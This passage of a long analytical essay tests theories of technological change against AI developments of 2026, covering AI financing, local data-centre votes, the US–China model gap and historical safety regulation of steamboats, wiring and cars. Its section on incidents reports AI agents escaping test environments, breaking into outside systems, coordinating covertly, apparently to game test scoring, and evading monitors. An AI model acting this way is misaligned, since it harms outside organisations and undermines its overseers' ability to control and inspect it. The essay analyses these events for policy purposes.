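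The Bank of England was worried more broadly about AI financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. As an example of circular financing, the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the chipmaker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

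The heavy borrowing and circular deals fit what Perez would expect late in an installation period, but the fall in share prices isn't yet the turning point in her theory. It is small compared with the 78% the Nasdaq lost after March 2000. An equal fall from the October 2026 record would take the index from about 27,600 to about 6,000. Companies were also still borrowing to build data centres, whereas a crash in Perez's sense stops most speculative investment. And the new AI rules of 2026 responded mainly to fears about safety, not to the financial upheaval that prompts reform in her theory.

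A real crash might also leave less behind than earlier ones did. Railways and fibre-optic cables lasted for decades, but O'Reilly points out that AI chips have a short useful life and expects more lasting value from the power supplies built for them. If new institutions and firms take five years to emerge after a crash, much of the computing equipment will be obsolete by then, and cheap electricity may be the main benefit left. That would weaken one of the ways in which bubbles lead to golden ages in Perez's theory.

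The autumn's losses also fit other theories. Diffusion theorists expect profits to arrive later than impatient investors hope. Competition theorists would point out that the companies kept spending anyway.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local data-centre measures, most of which would restrict construction in some way. They sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place where the industry won. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

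The votes support Jedlička's objection that scenarios of gradual decline leave out resistance. In his July talk, Narayanan also referred to a political backlash already under way, and warned that it would grow if AI researchers simply accepted that machines would do much of their work. But the near-unanimous results exaggerate the opposition, because measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised. The 40 or so victories in those places are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

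The votes also don't show that social groups are changing what AI becomes. A company that can't build a data centre in one county may build it in the next. Unlike the London authorities that kept electricity systems small for decades, American towns have power over land and sometimes water, but not over the design of a model that runs elsewhere. The votes would affect AI's direction only if they made computing power scarce nationally or forced companies to accept different terms, such as paying for their own power stations.

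Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors feared a slowdown in data-centre construction after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Politics may have contributed to the fall in share prices. Perez expects the crash to come before the political change, but here political opposition came early enough to unsettle investors.

### American and Chinese AI

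If competition sets the direction of technological change, rivals should end up with similar AI. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

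The gap between the two countries' computing hardware is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is trying to close this gap by making similar equipment itself. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. This fits the competition theory, which predicts that a state that loses access to a rival's technology will build its own version.

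The short lag is harder to reconcile with the expectation that the laboratory with the most computers will pull away from the rest, but released models may hide a growing lead. Mowshowitz points out that METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only with the company's unreleased models included. If the largest laboratories keep their best systems for research, the public gap could stay at three months while the real one widens.

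Countries whose models have similar scores can also be developing different kinds of AI. O'Reilly describes Chinese laboratories as aiming for cheap, efficient models, and Chinese investors as more interested in robots than in office software. Competition theorists can attribute this to the shortage of chips, while sociologists can attribute it to China having more factories and different officials. We could distinguish between these explanations if chips became plentiful in China. Scarcity would be the reason for the difference if Chinese companies then closed their models and spent as heavily as American ones, whereas local priorities would explain it better if they kept making cheap open models and robots for another decade.

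### Indicators and values that would count against each theory

The thresholds in this table are judgements. Another analyst could choose different ones but would have to fix them before the results came in.

| Theory | What to measure, and where it stood in late 2026 | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Research feedback | Efficiency of AI on a fixed stock of computers, once AI leads at least 90% of a top laboratory's research (Claude led 26% at Anthropic in August) | Each doubling takes longer than the last for three years |
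| Diffusion | Growth in US output per hour (2.1% over the year) | More than 4% a year for three years running before 2032, with equal gains in firms that haven't reorganised |
| Investment cycles | Productivity growth and the value of AI companies (Nasdaq about 12% below its record) | Productivity growth above 3% a year for five years before 2035, with no crash that halves AI companies' value |
| Competition | Market shares of open-weight and closed models where both are legal (best open model about three months behind) | One kind is clearly better value for five years, yet the other keeps over half the market without subsidy or legal protection |
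| Social construction | Data-centre capacity, and the terms on which companies build it (industry lost nearly all of 41 local votes) | By 2030 companies have built everything they planned before the votes, on the same terms |
| Momentum | Votes on expansion in places that already depend on data centres for jobs and taxes | Such places reject expansion as often as places that have none |
| Transition theory | Share of a regulated profession, such as accountancy, held by new AI firms | More than 25% by 2032 in a country with no outside shock that analysts had named beforehand |

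The diffusion row needs both of its conditions, because rapid productivity growth in firms that had spent years reorganising would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view except for its early date. The momentum row is the easiest to check, since election officials publish the results and local tax records show which places depend on data centres.

OpenAI's next few base models may give an early hint about research feedback, because perplexity should fall more slowly in 2027 if the company was only catching up. Capability tests may be less helpful, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

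## Safety: conflicting predictions and the record of accidents

Economic statistics may not show which theory is right until the 2030s. Governments have to choose safety rules for AI before then, and the theories imply incompatible rules. Steamboats, electric wiring and cars offer some evidence, because all three killed people for years before anyone made them reasonably safe.

### Where the theories conflict

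Four conflicts follow from the mechanisms that the theories propose.

1. Does slow adoption leave time to learn? In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. If deployment is slow, people can learn from small accidents before large ones happen. Research feedback implies that a laboratory puts its strongest systems to work on its own research before customers or regulators see them. The danger then starts in the laboratory, and each new generation of AI leaves less time to study the last.
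2. Does competition reward safety or erode it? The competition theory predicts that a costly precaution survives only if it wins business or every serious rival has to take it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms often race to cut corners, and they name steamboats as an example. But they expect such a race to end once regulators make firms pay for their accidents.
3. Does a disaster produce lasting rules? Perez and the transition theorists think a large enough shock can change a technology's course for good. Competition theorists expect developers to slow down for a while and then resume.
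4. Do early choices settle who controls a technology, or can people decide during deployment? Hughes's account of momentum favours early action, while change is still cheap. Diffusion theorists think people can keep adding controls for decades as they find out what goes wrong.

### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats provide the best evidence, because historians can compare the number of accidents with the distance people travelled. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) makes this comparison for the Mississippi and the other western rivers. Congress passed safety laws in July 1838 and August 1852. The table averages the paper's yearly rates.

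| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before the first law took effect | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 law | 2 | 28 |

Explosions were already becoming rarer, which could make either law appear effective, so Langlois and colleagues estimated how far each law moved the rate away from its trend. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, while the 1852 law cut explosions by about 65%. When they repeated the calculation with imaginary laws in 1848 and 1850, they found no significant effect, which makes it more likely that the 1852 law caused the drop.

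In its 1838 law, the U.S. Congress tried to make steamboat inspectors independent by excluding anyone with an interest in making steam engines. But the inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them per visit, and the law didn't specify what they should check. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't have paid damages.

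The 1852 law created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors no longer depended on steamboat owners for fees. Once a year they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which exposed weak metal without an explosion. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The U.S. Congress told officials to withhold a passenger steamboat's papers until its owners complied.

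Supporters soon declared success. Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* carried the boast of one that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months of 1853. The data of Langlois and colleagues imply about 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1852 and 10 in 1853, but 114 in 1854. The improvement was real, though one good year exaggerated it. (An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, gives more than 700 deaths for the eight months before the law, perhaps because it includes other waters.)

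Most of the long decline had other causes. Boilermakers replaced cast-iron parts with wrought iron, and a new kind of pump supplied boilers with water while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. After an explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular belief that the water turned into explosive gas. Few people on the rivers heard of this until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts. Langlois and colleagues suggest that research may have done more for safety than regulation, but this is a guess because their model doesn't measure research.

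If the earlier trend had continued, explosions in 1853 would have been more than four times as frequent as they actually were, but explosions in 1860 would have been less than twice as frequent. The law seems to have brought owners to a level of safety about ten years sooner than they would have reached it anyway.

Effective federal rules on boilers did not arrive until 1852, 28 years after a member of the House introduced the first bill and 14 years after the first federal law. Alabama required inspections from 1826, but state laws covered only travel within each state, which made them virtually useless, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. By 1848, explosions had killed an estimated 3,270 people.

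### Electrical codes and fire insurers

Fire insurers wrote most of the early American rules for electric wiring. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and around then insurers in New York and New England began telling customers how to install wires, because insurers had to pay when a bad connection burned down a mill. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago, backed by insurers, to test electrical equipment. Several competing codes circulated until insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897.

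National rules thus came roughly fifteen years after Edison's station, without an act of Congress. Insurers could move quickly because they paid for the fires and could refuse to cover a building. They had less reason to protect people in the street. New York State ordered companies to bury their overhead wires in 1884, but they mostly ignored the order. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died among live wires above a crowded Manhattan street, and within months city workers were cutting wires down. Without reliable accident rates for those years, the case is better evidence of how rules arise than of how many lives they save.

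AI insurance could work in a similar way for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a billing agent that sends wrong invoices. It would work less well for a rare catastrophe, because an insurer would have no past losses on which to base a price and might go bankrupt before paying the claims.

### Cars before and after 1966

In the United States, national safety rules took longest to arrive for cars. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, almost sixty years after the first Model T. Crashes were then killing about 50,000 people a year, but no single crash prompted the law. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, and General Motors then made him famous by hiring detectives to investigate him.

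Langlois and colleagues reproduce the National Safety Council's death rates to compare cars with steamboats.

| Years | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

The rate had fallen by 70% before the first federal standards applied to new cars in 1968. As with steamboats, people learned a good deal without national rules. But progress had almost stopped by then. The rate fell by only 8% in the decade to 1967, then by 39% in the next decade. The law probably helped, because manufacturers had to fit seat belts and steering columns that gave way in a crash. Drivers were also moving onto safer motorways, though, and in 1974 the government imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by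 taking more risks, which would have cancelled some of the benefit.

Manufacturers could have fitted many of these features earlier. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956 but was outsold by Chevrolet, and many people in the industry concluded, perhaps unfairly, that safety didn't sell.

### AI agents that entered outside systems

The AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing what their systems could do. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack through an unsanctioned message board. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how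 the test would score them. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It added a fourth case from January, which the first search had missed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two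 faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also had an incident in which agents with internet access acted against real people. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists further cases, including one in which Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

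Anthropic's models and those in the Institute's test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, because testers wanted to see the models' full abilities. The incidents are good evidence of what can happen before a release but weak evidence of how released products behave.

### Disagreement about what "safe" means

Sociologists who study social construction would object that all four questions assume everyone means the same thing by safety. Carmakers used to blame crashes on bad drivers, so to them safety meant careful driving. Nader asked why an ordinary mistake should kill the driver. Seat belts make sense if safety means surviving such a mistake, but they do nothing to improve driving.

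After the 1852 law, the Treasury introduced a patented device, the Evans safety guard, to prevent steamboat explosions. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the engineers' revolt against it. An inspector who counted boats with the device might have reported progress even though the engineers saw none.

OpenAI and the state of California disagree in much the same way about the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the state was singling out the company over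 a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. On California's view, a safe company contains its systems and watches them closely, and a court can order it to do so. If the whole industry has yet to solve the problem, more research and shared standards would seem more useful than penalties for one firm.

A committee of British MPs found ten gaps in the country's rules for AI, the first being that nobody had defined which harms and risks are acceptable (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Without that definition, people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether the system was safe.

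### Whether there is time to learn

Diffusion theory fits the history of boiler and car accidents well. These accidents happened in use, people learned from them over decades, and the Franklin Institute could study explosions in a quarry without endangering passengers. Research feedback better explains where the trouble started in 2026, when agents reached outside companies from test environments. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

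Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with a working internet connection is already in use, whatever its developer calls it. They recommended in 2025 that each system have access only to what it needs, and following that advice would have prevented at least Anthropic's four incidents. Laboratories also learned quickly from one another, since Anthropic reported its first cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. This is a good defence of the methods they recommend but a weaker one of their advice to focus on deployment in each industry, because hospital and bank regulators have no authority over a laboratory's tests.

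Existing rules for AI developers may also not cover the testing and use of agents inside a laboratory before release. An American executive order of June 2026 sought voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, but agents may work inside a laboratory for much longer than that. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

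Learning from accidents also requires people to see what went wrong. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. Engineers came to understand boilers better the longer they used them, but if AI becomes harder to inspect as people adopt it, people will learn less from each year of slow adoption.

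### Whether competition rewards safety

Steamboats and cars both became safer per mile in competitive markets before effective federal rules arrived, so competition doesn't always erode safety. But competing businesses still neglected some precautions, especially those that customers couldn't judge, such as using strong enough boiler plate. Steamboat owners and other businessmen pushed for the licensing of engineers in 1852. Langlois and colleagues suggest they may have done so because an owner who hired only good engineers had higher costs than rivals who didn't, and a rule that bound everyone removed the temptation to hire worse ones. This is what the competition theory predicts, and it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that regulation can end a race.

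Anthropic's pledges to pause are a harder case for them. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A competition theorist would have expected this, because no law required Anthropic's rivals to pause too, and it could have lost customers and its leading position by pausing.

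Narayanan and Kapoor's best counterexample is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and moved towards closure. Uber sold its self-driving unit after a poor safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these results. But a crash is easy to trace to one company, and officials could take away Cruise's licence. The two writers contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about who or what caused the harm, and companies copied one another's more aggressive feeds. Laboratory tests resemble social media because outsiders can't easily see a failure. Even Anthropic didn't notice its January incident until August.

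Both companies have since let in outside evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and said it could not veto their reports (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*). In November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organisations that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. No law required any of this, which counts somewhat against the competition theory. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by pausing, and admitting them may please customers and regulators. The companies also decide how much access to give, so the evaluators depend on them somewhat as the inspectors of 1838 depended on boat owners. The evidence against the theory would be much stronger if a company delayed an important release because of an evaluator's report while a rival went ahead.

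### Whether disasters bring lasting rules

The *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, and Congress passed a steamboat safety law within three months. That law hardly worked, and effective rules took another 14 years and more disasters. Those rules lasted, as did the car standards of 1966, so the record fits Perez and the transition theorists better than it fits the view that competition will undo every reform. It gives less support to the idea that a single shock is enough. Car safety had no such shock, and wiring rules came largely from insurers who wanted to pay for fewer fires.

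A competition theorist could reply that Mississippi steamboats had no foreign competition, and that Detroit supplied most American cars in 1966. Rules last when every serious rival has to obey them, and AI companies have rivals abroad. This is the strongest reply any of the theories has to the historical record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, which gives each government its own reason to be careful, as with nuclear power. Their answer applies better to a faulty medical program than to an agent that can break into computers in other countries.

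By early December 2026, governments had responded to the incidents mainly by using existing law and proposing new laws. California sued OpenAI in November, asking a court to order changes and take away any profits from the practices it objected to. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. Britain had no law on frontier AI safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the country's AI Security Institute relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

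The most forceful American measure came before any of these incidents became public. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The accidents therefore did not cause this new firmness.

The record has one small example of what happens after a pause. The UK's AI Security Institute stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident in the summer and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Competition theorists would expect the quick return, but the institute also changed its practice by adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Five months is too short to judge the larger response, given how long Congress took to act on boilers.

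### Whether control can wait

Americans imposed effective safety rules on steamboats, wires and cars after each was already in wide use. A strict version of momentum therefore predicts safety rules badly, as it does ownership, and diffusion theory has the better record. Hughes's defenders could reply that the 1966 law gave Americans seat belts, but they still lived in suburbs where they had to drive. Late rules work on parts that manufacturers can replace, and much less well on what people have built around the machine.

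Much therefore depends on which features of AI can be changed late, as cars were when seat belts were added, and which will be as hard to reverse as suburbs. A government can still act late against a closed model that runs on its developer's computers, as the Commerce Department showed in June. It can't recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies, and the British committee lists safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps. Readable reasoning may be a borderline case, because if developers come to depend on models that don't write their reasoning down, a regulator who later wants to read it may have to demand weaker products.

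Acting early carries a different risk, that of regulating the wrong thing. After the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, the House considered an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers. A congressional report of 1832 recorded more injuries from low-pressure boilers than from high-pressure ones. That doesn't prove high-pressure boilers were safer, since the comparison ignores how much people used each kind, but it suggests that a ban would have rested on a guess. A ban would also have outlawed the engine best suited to the western rivers.

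### Policies under the wrong theory

The table follows van Asselt and Rotmans in placing each policy in a world that doesn't match its designers' beliefs.

| Policy | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI mainly where hospitals, banks and other customers use it | Danger arises in use | Systems do harm from inside laboratories before a regulator sees them |
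| Confine advanced AI to a few guarded laboratories | Danger arises in research | A few companies or officials gain control for no good reason, and ordinary failures continue |
| Rely on customers and voluntary pledges | Competition rewards safety | Companies drop costly precautions, especially those outsiders can't see |
| Delay national rules until rivals sign a treaty | Competition defeats any rule that rivals don't share | People suffer accidents that national rules would have prevented |
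| Keep strict laws ready for use after a disaster | Disasters bring lasting rules | Legislators pass the laws too late, or drop them when a rival gains ground |
| Write detailed technical rules now | Early choices settle control | The rules ban the wrong designs and are soon out of date |
| Add controls as problems appear | Control can wait | People already depend on models that nobody can recall or inspect |

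Inspecting laboratories that turn out to be harmless would waste money and some of the researchers' time, but missing a serious escape could do irreversible damage. That is a reason for some supervision of laboratories even if one thinks diffusion theory is probably right. It doesn't justify confining AI to a few laboratories, because concentrated power can also be hard to reverse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against such restrictions because they depend on a single chokepoint, and proposes spreading defences across society instead. Better-defended companies would be useful under either theory, since an attacking agent poses much the same threat to them whether it came from a criminal or a laboratory.

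Mandatory incident reporting also looks worthwhile under all the theories, provided it covers tests inside laboratories. Diffusion theorists need accident records to learn from, while believers in research feedback need early warning. A duty that applies to every company in a market gives none of them an advantage. However, a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it began, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed a case. A reporting law would need to make companies keep records of what their agents do and let someone outside the company search those records.
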